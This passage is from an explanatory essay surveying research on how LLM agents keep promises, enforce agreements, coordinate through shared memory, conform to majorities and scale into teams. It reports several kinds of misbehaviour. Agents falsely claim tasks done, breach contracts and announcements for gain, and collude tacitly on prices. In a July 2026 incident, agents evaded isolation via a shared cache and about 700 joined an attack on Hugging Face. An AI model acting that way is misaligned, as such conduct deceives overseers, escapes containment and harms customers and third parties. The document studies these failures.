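An agent's promise works best when it binds the agent's role, such as "the discount agent", whichever context currently fills it. If the promise bound only the context that made it, a reset would end it. If it bound the model, it might bind both parties, since the two checkout agents may run on the same model. Binding the role requires a record outside any one context. If an agent has several copies, one of them also needs to be named as responsible for any action the agent promised. Otherwise, two copies that each remember promising to book a room may book it twice or each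 leave it to the other. A promise not to edit a file can bind every copy without this problem.

Some promises are impossible to keep from the moment they are made. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study replies such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that won't run again until the user writes. They sent four small open models 293 requests that invite such replies. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of replies promised something impossible or falsely reported it as done. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in only 4.4%.

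Telling the small models when they run cut their failures on impossible requests by nearly half. It made no difference when they had a scheduling tool, because they still promised reminders without setting any. Tang and colleagues therefore count a promise that depends on a tool as real only if the agent calls the tool in the same turn. Similarly, a checkout agent that says "I'll tell you if I change this later" should immediately write the promise where its successor will read it.

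### Who may cancel a promise

An agent also has to know when it has been released from a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts an assistant in a scripted workplace chat. In a typical case, Alice asks it to book a room once the agenda is final, and it promises to. Somebody then cancels the request, either Alice herself, a colleague she has put in charge of it, another colleague, her manager or a bot. After some unrelated messages, a notice appears that the agenda is final. The assistant should book the room unless the cancellation came from Alice or from somebody authorised by her or by company policy.

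The smaller models tended to lose track of cancellations. After Alice herself cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise in 69% of runs, often after replying "Understood." Larger models kept track of cancellations but followed instructions from the wrong people. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise when an ordinary colleague cancelled it in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models did so in at least two thirds of runs.

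Adding a paragraph to the instructions about who may cancel a promise largely corrected the larger models, but the small ones still forgot. Adding a note that listed the promise and whom the agent owed it to made three models worse. With the note, Gemma carried out 74% of cancelled promises, up from 53%, because the note still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it.

A ledger that the agent updated itself cut that rate to 4%. But when the five models that used a ledger were not given the rule about who may cancel, they also recorded 42% to 85% of cancellations from people who had no right to make them. GPT-6 Luna handled 49% of cases correctly with the rule alone, 43% with the ledger alone and 83% with both. Adding the ledger to the rule improved the other four models by 4 to 10 points, which could be due to chance.

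These runs lasted at most 29 steps and involved no resets or summaries. But a summary can go wrong in the same way as the note, so it has to keep what the agent promised, to whom, whether the promise is still open, and who last changed it.

### Promises in games

An agent can remember a promise perfectly and still break it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-round games. In one, diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person eating it and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. If five diners all order the cheap dish, each comes out $3 ahead. If one of them switches, that diner gets

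$$10 - \frac{8 + 4 \times 2}{5} = 6.80$$

and the other four get $1.80 each.

The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. On average, the models departed from their announced choice in 56.6% of cases. That figure overstates how often they betrayed anyone, because the researchers assigned the announcements, using every possible combination, and many departures did no harm. For example, a model that had announced an evening at home might go to a bar that would otherwise be empty. Models took 72.9% of their chances to gain without hurting the group and 38.4% of their chances to gain at its expense.

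The study also reports that when models broke promises, they mostly did not mention it in their reasoning. But the models were prompted to give only "brief reasoning" and to maximise their outcome, so not mentioning a promise is weak evidence that they overlooked it.

In *When Agents Lie* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, models made their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted. How often GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 kept their announcements varied widely between games. Claude kept every announcement in a game where the group's reward depends on its least hard-working member, but broke 61.9% of them in a game where one player has to volunteer to bear a cost.

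In the games with the highest breach rates, agents had already planned most of the breaches privately. But a breach here is any mismatch between what an agent announces and what it does, and in the diners' game this included opposite kinds of behavior. GPT-5.2's agents broke 96.7% of their announcements, ordered the expensive dish and earned $2 each. Llama's agents broke 98.4%, which made their announcements useless as information. They mostly announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and they earned $2.99 each, nearly as much as they could.

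Experience sometimes helped agents keep to their announcements. Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round of the diners' game and 6% in the second, though the rate later settled between 12% and 28%. Mixed groups did not correct themselves. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding, and the resulting gaps in earnings lasted all ten rounds. Partners running on different models should therefore agree explicitly on what an announcement commits them to.

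### Making cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among agents that want only their own points. It used four social dilemmas, in which each player gains by exploiting the others but everyone does better if all cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets nothing.

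Under *repetition*, the same players have an 80% chance of playing another round after each one, so a game lasts five rounds on average. If both cooperate throughout, each expects 2 × 5 = 10 points. A player who defects in the first round and faces a defector in every later round expects 3 + 4 × 1 = 7.

*Reputation* gives players a new partner each round and shows them the partner's past choices.

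*Mediation* lets players hand their move to a program whose rules everyone can read. The program might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player then never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and earns 2 points instead of 1 if the other player also delegates.

*Contracts* attach payments to moves. Suppose that anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting earns 1 because the payments cancel.

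The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators' rules and the contracts. In the table, 0% is what players earn when all defect, and 100% is what they earn when all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 32% | Not tested |
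| Reputation, with past partners' histories too | 23% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The margins of error leave the order of the top three uncertain. The figures after selection also come partly from removing weak models such as GPT-4o, not from any model learning to cooperate. Reputation did poorly because the models made little use of it. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history.

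Incentives work only on agents that respond to them. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction in which honest bidding is always the best strategy. One model bid its exact valuation in all 30 trials. Another did so in only one trial, although its other bids were close to its valuation.

### Contracts in plain language

In *CoopEval*, software makes the payments, so agents can't sign a contract and then ignore it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) removes that guarantee. One agent plays a caterer and another a customer. They negotiate a contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over 11 weeks in which ingredient prices can change and supplies can spoil or go missing. Neither can send messages or renegotiate after signing.

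In a contingent contract, what each party must do depends on what happens. Suppose a caterer promises 60 meals a week for £600. A contingency clause might cut the next payment by £10 for every missing meal, carry missing meals over to the next week, allow other dishes of equal value, or let the customer end the contract after a breach. Without such clauses, a spoiled delivery puts the caterer in breach, and the parties have not agreed what happens next.

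Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated 162 times and reached 159 agreements. When nothing was random, the agreements were close to the best possible. But 24 of the 159 (15.1%) left one party worse off on average than no deal, even if both sides complied. These bad deals were concentrated where prices and supplies varied most. In one of those environments, only three of the nine pairings of models reached deals that, on average, benefited both sides. A simple program that opened with a high demand and gradually lowered it did better than the models. None of the agreements had contingency clauses unless the prompt encouraged them, and adding them did little to improve the contracts.

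Sajja and colleagues then gave the models ready-made contracts and partners that complied as long as the model did. The models breached first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate as a customer, typically withholding the last payment once it had received all the food. It earned 366 points on average, compared with 344 for a program that honoured the contract. The models breached about as often even when the contracts were easy to fulfil.

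The prompt told the agents to maximise their own utility, and customers faced no penalty in the game for skipping the last payment. The agents also could not talk to each other, which makes some breaches look worse than they would in business. One Claude Opus 5 caterer stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, which is when a real caterer would call the customer. Telling the models not to breach first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced first breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1%. These instructions also lowered the models' earnings, so an operator who cares only about profit has a reason to omit them.

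### Twenty commands for the whole team

Enforcement matters most when no single agent can keep the agreement alone. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) used a task in which a planner, an executor and a verifier share a limit of 20 commands. The team can exceed the limit even if every command is sensible on its own. Each version below had five runs, all with the same model.

| Version | Runs over the limit |
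|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Agents see a live count | 4 of 5 |
| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Software gives the executor 14 commands and the verifier 6 | 0 of 5 |

The ordinary teams ran 57 to 72 commands. The live count lowered the median from 70 to 29, so the agents responded to it, but not enough. Another five runs with a live count also produced four violations.

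Four violations in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, and the result comes from one task and one model. The zero in the third row does not depend on the number of runs, because software that refuses the 21st command makes it impossible to exceed the limit. It is still unclear whether refusal hurts performance. Average progress on the task was 0.874 out of 1 with refusal and 0.860 for the ordinary team, which shows no sign of harm, but so few runs could miss a moderate effect.

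Software can enforce a limit only on what it counts. An earlier attempt at enforcement failed in all 27 runs because the software capped an internal count that the task already limited, while the teams ran 22 to 67 shell commands against a limit of 20.

### Agreeing before acting

Software can easily enforce a budget by counting. It can't as easily check whether a change to the total function is the one the agents agreed on, but it can require them to agree before anyone acts. In *CoAct*, a system presented at ICML 2026, agents read, search and calculate independently and post their findings to a shared memory, but they jointly choose any action that changes shared or outside state.

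For the checkout agents, this would mean reading files and running tests freely but deciding together on each merge. Proposer amnesia, which broke agreements in the resource game, would be less likely because the agents would make the joint choice just before acting. In four areas, from mathematics to customer assistance, *CoAct* did better than a single agent, agents that worked in parallel without talking, and agents that talked freely. Adding agents beyond a small team did not always help.

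Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, point out that agents changing the same files at once face an old problem, which database designers handle with concurrency control. Commitments between programs also have a long history. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, contrast two ways of defining what a message means. Early standards defined it by the sender's beliefs and intentions, which other agents can't inspect. The alternative defines it by the commitments the message creates. For example, a seller's offer commits the seller to supply the goods if the buyer accepts, and acceptance commits the buyer to pay. Anyone who has the messages can work out who owes what, which suits LLM agents well because their intentions are hard to establish.

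This kind of protocol need not fix the order of events. In one example, a buyer sends a request, and then payment and shipment can happen in either order or at the same time. A program checks every possible sequence before any agent runs. In a faulty version, it found that both parties could fill in the same field with different values, and that the purchase could never finish because no one could fill in another field. But checking cannot make a party act. A seller who has shipped and received no payment can't tell whether the payment is late or the buyer never sent it, so the example has the seller send up to five daily reminders.

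A2A, a current standard for messages between agents, specifies how agents find one another and hand over tasks but, as Albayaydh and Zhao note, guarantees nothing about the agreements they make. Some newer systems add records of these agreements. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) records each delegated job from request to completion and requires the agent to supply evidence that the job is complete. That would address the CooperBench failure in which an agent reported a check it had never added. *GenCoord* (2026) tests separately whether agents kept their commitments and whether doing so completed the task, since agents can carry out a bad plan faithfully.

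### When a plan ought to be dropped

Suppose software lets only the discount agent edit the total function. If that agent runs out of budget at step 40, the currency agent can't finish. If the payment company announces that it needs every line of the order in euros, both agents will be stuck with a method that no longer works. Without enforcement, an agent could adapt in either case, but it could also break the agreement for its own convenience.

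How strictly to enforce an agreement depends on how much harm a breach does and how easily somebody can reverse it. The system should block any payment over a spending limit, because the money is gone by the time anyone complains. An agreement about whether to convert currency first or last needs less enforcement, because a test on a euro order will expose a mismatch and the agents can change the code before the merge. For agreements like this, it is enough that an agent can't depart from them silently. Levesque and colleagues' rule allows plans to change in this way, since it requires an agent that finds the goal hopeless to say so.

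Agents can also build flexibility into the agreement itself. The checkout agents could write: "The discount agent alone edits the total function until step 60 or until it reports that it has finished. After that, either agent may edit it. Both agree to any change in the order of conversion before either makes it." In this contingent contract, the time limit keeps the function from staying locked if the discount agent stops running, and the last sentence lets the agents drop the plan together. Software can enforce the lock and its expiry from the step count alone, without judging the agents' reasons.

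The two agents can release each other from this agreement, because each made its promise to the other, but not from what their users asked for. The tournament truce in the migration experiment went wrong because the agents acted as if they could set aside their users' requests.

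## Coordination without agreement

The checkout agents' agreement about the total function requires a proposal, an acceptance and software that enforces the lock, but plenty of coordination needs none of these. Termites build a nest without a plan by responding to the material that others have left, a process biologists call stigmergy. If LLM agents can work the same way, some of the five conditions are unnecessary for some jobs, as the minimal theories suggest.

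### Two halves of a product

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave each of four agents a short arithmetic problem. Two of the agents needed each other's results. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the second had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. The other two agents could solve their problems alone.

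Four agents shared one store of named values, and each could list, read and write entries. Entries did not show which agent had written them. The prompts did not mention other agents, and they described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, meant to save it from redoing intermediate work. Each agent had at most 20 steps, and its prompt included the instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting".

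In this run, the agents used GPT-6 Astra. All four checked the store first, found it empty, and then saved their own results. The pair used the names from the task text. When they checked again, each read its partner's entry and submitted 1,326.

Abrahamsson and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A second researcher in their group rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without seeing the original code or results. The table shows how many valid runs in the first version reached each stage.

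| Model | Valid runs | One of the pair saved a result | An agent read another's entry | Both of the pair answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-5 nano | 49 | 49 | 45 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 49 | 34 | 26 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
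| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models differed little in how often they read other agents' entries once a list had shown them that such entries existed. They did so in 213 of 215 runs in the first version and 280 of 286 in the second. The low-scoring models mostly failed earlier, because they did not share their results. In a later test, the researchers put each partner's value into the store beforehand. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had saved nothing in 100 runs, then solved all 50 runs in both versions.

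The rebuilt experiment produced much the same pattern with the original prompts. The main exceptions were GPT-5.4 mini, whose agents read another agent's entry in 25% of runs instead of 53%, and GPT-5.4, which lost 49 of its 50 runs because the software rejected the format of its replies. When the second researcher wrote new prompts, GPT-6 Astra's pairs succeeded in only 13 of 50 runs. Other settings changed too, so the wording may not be the reason for the low success rate.

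### A second look

To check that the shared store was responsible, Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store without changing the prompt. GPT-6 Astra's successes fell from 49 of 50 to none in the first version, and from 47 to none in the second.

They then restored the shared store and deleted the instruction to check the workspace again. GPT-6 Astra's agents had read each other's entries in all 50 runs with the instruction. Without it, they did so in one run of 50, in both versions of the experiment.

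The reason is mostly timing. Every agent in these tests checked the store in its first step, when it was still empty, and partners typically saved their first result one step later. In the first version, 99 of 100 GPT-6 Astra agents with the instruction checked again after their partner had saved something, compared with none without it. The agents also saved less often without the instruction, in 28 and 23 runs instead of 50. Removing it cut GPT-5.4 mini's reads from 33 runs to 11 in the first version but had no effect in the second, where many of its runs were invalid. Claude Sonnet 5 saved so little that the instruction made no difference.

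For the checkout agents, the instruction "reread the shared notes before you finish" might help more than a request to collaborate. An operator could easily add or remove that instruction without thinking about teamwork.

### Notes to self

Abrahamsson and colleagues don't conclude that the agents intended to coordinate, partly because GPT-6 Astra's agents saved their results about equally often in shared and private stores. I think this is weaker evidence against intent than it looks. The prompts were identical, so an agent couldn't know which kind of store it had, and an agent that hoped others would read its result would have saved it either way.

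The agents' written reasoning is more informative. Of the 381 members of pairs that read another agent's entry in the first version, 21 mentioned another party. One of them, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, expected to find a value "in the cache from another worker". None of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents among the 381 mentioned anyone else. Twenty of the 21 mentioned the other party before seeing anyone else's entry, so they were guessing from the task. The agents that mentioned no other party apparently treated C_A as a variable to look up. Settling the question would take an experiment that varies what an agent can know about its possible readers.

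The agents therefore succeeded without promises or a plan of their own, and probably without a partner model. But the researchers had already planned the work by dividing the calculation in two and giving both agents the names of both halves. The store was less helpful when agents had to invent names. The two agents with separate problems both saved their answers as "eighth_term", so one answer overwrote the other. The agent that lost its answer read back 77, recognised the error and submitted its own 52.

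Agents that notice each other can also start to communicate and act together. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into a July 2026 incident. Agents in OpenAI test environments that were meant to be isolated found traces of one another in a shared cache of software packages and turned part of it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Operators who don't want agents to communicate should give them separate storage, because any storage they share can carry messages.

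### Following the majority

The pair with the split calculation needed each other's results. In a simpler kind of coordination, agents only have to end up making the same choice. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) tested whether groups do this without being told to agree.

Each agent starts with one of two options, named with arbitrary letters. The software picks one agent at a time, lists the current choices of all the others and asks which option it wants to support. Agents have no memory of earlier rounds. Let $m$ be the lead of the first option, meaning the number of its supporters minus the number of its opponents, divided by the size of the group. De Marzo and colleagues found that for almost every model, the chance of picking the first option follows

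$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right]$$

The majority force $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority. When $\beta$ is 0, agents pick either option with equal probability. Suppose that 30 of 50 agents back the first option, so their lead $m$ is 10 of 50, or 0.2. If $\beta$ is 1, the next agent picks that option about 60% of the time, which only preserves the lead. If $\beta$ is 3, it picks that option 77% of the time, and the lead grows.

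Complete agreement demands more. An agent facing a unanimous group still breaks ranks with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. If each of $N$ agents chooses once, fewer than one will do so on average when

$$N e^{-2\beta}<1, \quad\text{or}\quad \beta>\tfrac12\ln N$$

The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. If a model departs from the majority once in 100 choices, a group of 30 agents can stay coordinated, but a group of 1,000 would always have about ten dissenters.

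For most models, the majority force also weakened as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that full consensus becomes impractical at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the threshold for consensus at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so these limits don't apply to current models. The stronger models generally had higher limits, which suggests that newer ones would too.

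The claim that agents coordinate "beyond human scale" rests on a loose comparison. The human figure, about 200, is an estimate of how many personal relationships people can maintain. No group of people did the experiment, and a person given a full list of 999 choices could also find the more popular one. In Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), De Marzo calls majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself", and says it shows nothing about division of labour or reasoning about others' intentions.

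### When the majority is wrong

An arbitrary choice has no wrong answer. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of opinions on which a model may have a preference, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. They added a term $h$ for the strength of that preference:

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[\tanh(\beta(m+h))+1\right]$$

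Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.2. In an evenly divided group of 50, an agent picks its preferred option 69% of the time. If only 15 agents support that option, the next agent picks it 31% of the time, slightly above the option's current 30% share, so the group tends to drift back toward it. If only five support it, the next agent picks it 8% of the time, below its 10% share. The group then settles on the other option, which nearly all its members would have rejected if they had started from an even split.

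In the simulations, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents always ended up favoring renewable energy, however few supported it at the start. When asked whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, they chose self-identification if they started evenly split, but almost always stayed with biological sex if 90% started there. The researchers estimate that groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. When 35 agents that never changed their minds joined a group of 50 Gemma agents, the group adopted their opinion and kept it after they left.

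De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, a strong term for results that include pairs such as cats and dogs. Here it means only that the group went against the model's usual choice. The agents had to reply with a bare opinion, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum where the model had such a setting, so they couldn't argue or check anything.

Evidence is mixed on whether LLMs follow a wrong majority when a question has a correct answer. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people sometimes gave obviously wrong answers about the length of a line after everyone else in the room had done so. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked a model the same question many times, with and without an invented consensus, and found that frontier models conform. But in *Recognition,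 Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), two Llama models ignored a unanimous wrong majority almost every time, and gpt-oss-120B followed it only when the prompt named the experiment. A model's resistance to a majority in one set-up is therefore a poor guide to its resistance in another.

### Thirty agents and one branch name

Agents can also converge without seeing one another's choices, because copies of one model tend to think alike. In an early version of an Anthropic project where agents built a game, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a named line of work in a version-control system) called "mvp-game-loop". This would have been impressive if their task had been to pick the same name without communicating, but each agent wanted its own branch, so the names collided.

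The same habit does more damage when agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second, a tactic that helps one agent only if the others don't use it too. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

These examples come from experiments with Claude models, and Anthropic doesn't say how often such failures occur, but they show why similarity is a poor way to divide work. Suppose ten agents each choose one of ten jobs. They cover 6.5 jobs on average if they choose at random, but only one if they all reason their way to the same job. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on shared rules.

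### Matching prices

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents with identical costs sold goods, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

Sellers can sustain high prices in this way without an agreement because each can see the others' prices and respond, which penalizes price cuts. Suppose that two sellers pay $10 per item, and that 100 customers buy from whichever is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices are equal. At $15, each seller earns $250 a round. A seller that cuts its price to $14 earns $400 in that round, but if its rival then matches the new price, both earn $200 a round from then on. The cut gains $150 and costs $50 in every later round, so it lowers the seller's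 total profit if the market lasts more than three further rounds.

The result depends on who is selling and what their prompts emphasise. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents that gave weight to future profits charged about 22% more than the competitive price. Three charged 36% more, four 11% and five 3%. High prices also collapsed when LLM agents faced sellers that used Q-learning, an older trial-and-error learning method, because those sellers could not interpret the LLM agents' price signals. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that two prompts led to prices above the competitive level, though neither told agents to collude. Agents charged more when the prompt stressed long-run profit than when it pointed out that lower prices increase sales.

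Price matching also shows that successful coordination can harm people outside the group, because the sellers' extra profit comes from their customers.

### Telling a team from a crowd

If agents can match by thinking alike, the outcome alone may not show whether they are working together. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) proposes a way to measure this from a record of each agent's actions.

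Riedl measures synergy, which is information that several agents' actions provide together but no single one provides alone. For example, if a lamp is on exactly when one of its two switches is up and the other is down, you can't learn anything about whether it is on without knowing the positions of both switches. The opposite is redundancy, where each agent's action provides the same information. Riedl tests whether two agents' current guesses predict their next guesses better together than separately, and compares the result with results from shuffled records, where any real connection between the agents is gone.

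In a guessing game without messages, ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't know how many others are playing. Identical agents can get stuck. If the target is 437 and all ten say 43, the total is 430, and if all ten say 44, it is 440. They can succeed only if some agents act differently from others, for example if seven say 44 and three say 43.

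Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules, the second added an invented personality for each agent, and the third also told agents to think about what others might do. Synergy appeared with all three. Personalities made the differences between agents more stable. The guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably predicted how far off the group would be in the next round only with the third prompt. Synergy and redundancy together predicted success, though neither did alone. This makes sense because agents in the game have to work towards the same total while doing different things.

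The measure is promising, but the evidence is not yet strong. On one of the main tests, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than chance would normally produce, so the case for synergy depends on pooling the groups. The three prompts also produced similar success rates. The third changed the pattern of play, but Riedl's evidence that it improved results through synergy is borderline. With another model, Qwen3, some agents got stuck reasoning endlessly about how to reconcile their own search with the group's feedback.

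### What the checkout agents could leave unsaid

The agents could do some of the checkout job without an agreement. They could converge on a naming style by copying the existing code. They could also pass results to each other through a shared file, provided that each saves what it finds under a name the other will recognise and checks the file again before finishing. If the currency agent saves a note under "total function" saying that the function now returns an amount plus a currency, the discount agent can use the note without knowing who wrote it or why.

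But a shared file doesn't determine who writes a missing test. Either a person has to assign the job, as the researchers assigned the two halves of the calculation, or the agents have to agree on who will do it.

Following the majority can also preserve the original bug. Suppose that 20 places in the shop's program treat the total as a plain number and only the currency agent's new code attaches a currency. A discount agent that copies the most common pattern will repeat the mistake, and more agents of the same kind would only enlarge the majority. To avoid the mistake, an agent needs evidence from outside the group, such as a test order in euros, and must weigh it more heavily than the 20 examples.

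## Larger teams and agents that serve different users

If the shop puts sixteen agents on the checkout instead of two, with some working for marketing and some for accounts, the number of channels between agents rises from one to 16 × 15 / 2 = 120. If each agent sends one message to all the others, the software has to deliver 240 messages, and every agent has fifteen to read on top of its own work. Sixteen agents that notice a missing test can also all leave it to somebody else, whereas each agent in a pair might suspect that the job is its own. And when the agents answer to different people, no one person's instructions cover the whole job.

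### Searching and pooling

Adding agents makes some kinds of teamwork easier and others harder. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, give a formula for each. In a search, any agent can finish the job alone. If each of $N$ agents succeeds with probability $p$, the team succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

In pooling, one agent has to collect a piece of information from every other agent. If each transfer works with probability $q$, that agent ends up with everything with probability

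$$q^{\,N-1}$$

With $p$ at 20%, going from four agents to sixteen raises the chance of success from 59% to 97%. With $q$ at 95%, the same change lowers it from 86% to 46%. A transfer fails if the holder never sends the piece, or if the collector doesn't read it or records it wrongly.

Jha and colleagues trained small models in groups of four to pool information. Each agent held one number, and the group had to return all the numbers in order. Groups succeeded 93% of the time when training rewarded the whole group for a correct list, and 13% when it rewarded each agent only for its own list. Agents rewarded individually learned to read the others' numbers before sending theirs, and many stopped sending at all. Group-trained agents still did better in teams of up to twelve, but every method did badly at sixteen. In a maze search, six agents that could message each other beat six independent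 searchers by about seven points, mainly because they divided up the branches. Each version was trained only once, so the exact figures could differ in another run.

### Which jobs are worth dividing

Most real jobs mix searching with pooling. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. In one, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers. In the other three, an orchestrator directed the agents, the agents debated as peers, or both. The study used up to nine models per benchmark, for a total of 260 combinations of setup, model and benchmark. Teams and single agents had the same overall computing budget. The table shows the relative change in score from the single agent to each kind of team.

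| Task | Single agent's score | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line work | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

Averaged over all the results, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, so this figure doesn't help in deciding whether to use a team for a given job.

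Whether a larger team helps depends mainly on whether parts of the job have to wait for each other. In financial analysis, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and an orchestrator then combines their findings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes one agent three turns: look up the recipe, place the six blocks, craft. A team split this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, and spent its budget on messages about unnecessary work, since any agent could see the inventory and look up the recipe immediately.

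Kim and colleagues name two more features, which deserve less confidence. Extra agents tend to hurt when a single agent already scores above about 45%, because there is less left to gain, and when the task involves many tools, because a divided budget leaves each agent too little to use them well. Financial analysis and command-line work had almost the same solo score, yet teams gained a great deal on one and almost nothing on the other. Kim and colleagues call the effect of the solo score their most robust finding, but once they allowed for having only six benchmarks, the result that held up was that teams also score higher on tasks a single agent finds easy. They report only as a tendency that extra agents help less on such tasks. Their full statistical model explains 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to, though it picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out cases.

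Two other papers suggest that how a team divides its work matters as much as the task. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that teams with work assigned in advance sped up roughly as classic laws of parallel computing predict. Under the best known of these, Amdahl's law, a job can be done at most five times faster if a fifth of it has to happen in sequence, however many workers are added. Teams that divided the work themselves ran into conflicting edits, message overhead and slow members that held up the rest. *AutoSwarm* (2026) reports that teams working from a shared record of progress and dependencies completed more tasks than single agents on three benchmarks.

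Kim and colleagues conclude that, on a fixed token budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too few tokens for reasoning. Single agents took about 7 turns per task, while teams with an orchestrator took 28 and hybrid teams took 44. An operator who can pay for more tokens need not keep to that limit.

### Forty-five bug hunters

Anthropic tested much larger teams, which it calls swarms, on two jobs. In the first, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own machine, and all of them had the same prompt and could post to a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each assigned to particular parts of the code.

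With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about ten flaws per million tokens for the swarm and three for the independent agents. But the independent agents had been told to look in the core directories, and roughly half of the swarm's flaws were outside them. Counting only the core code, the swarm found about five flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable. Most of the swarm's advantage therefore came from its larger budget and its freedom to look elsewhere. It's hard to say how much the forum added, since no group of agents had the same freedom without a forum.

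The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so the swarm missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. The swarm's agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. An operator with a large budget would do well to run both methods.

### Eighty game developers

In the second job, agents depended on each other's code. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Anthropic measured what share of the agents' proposed changes ended up in the main program and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

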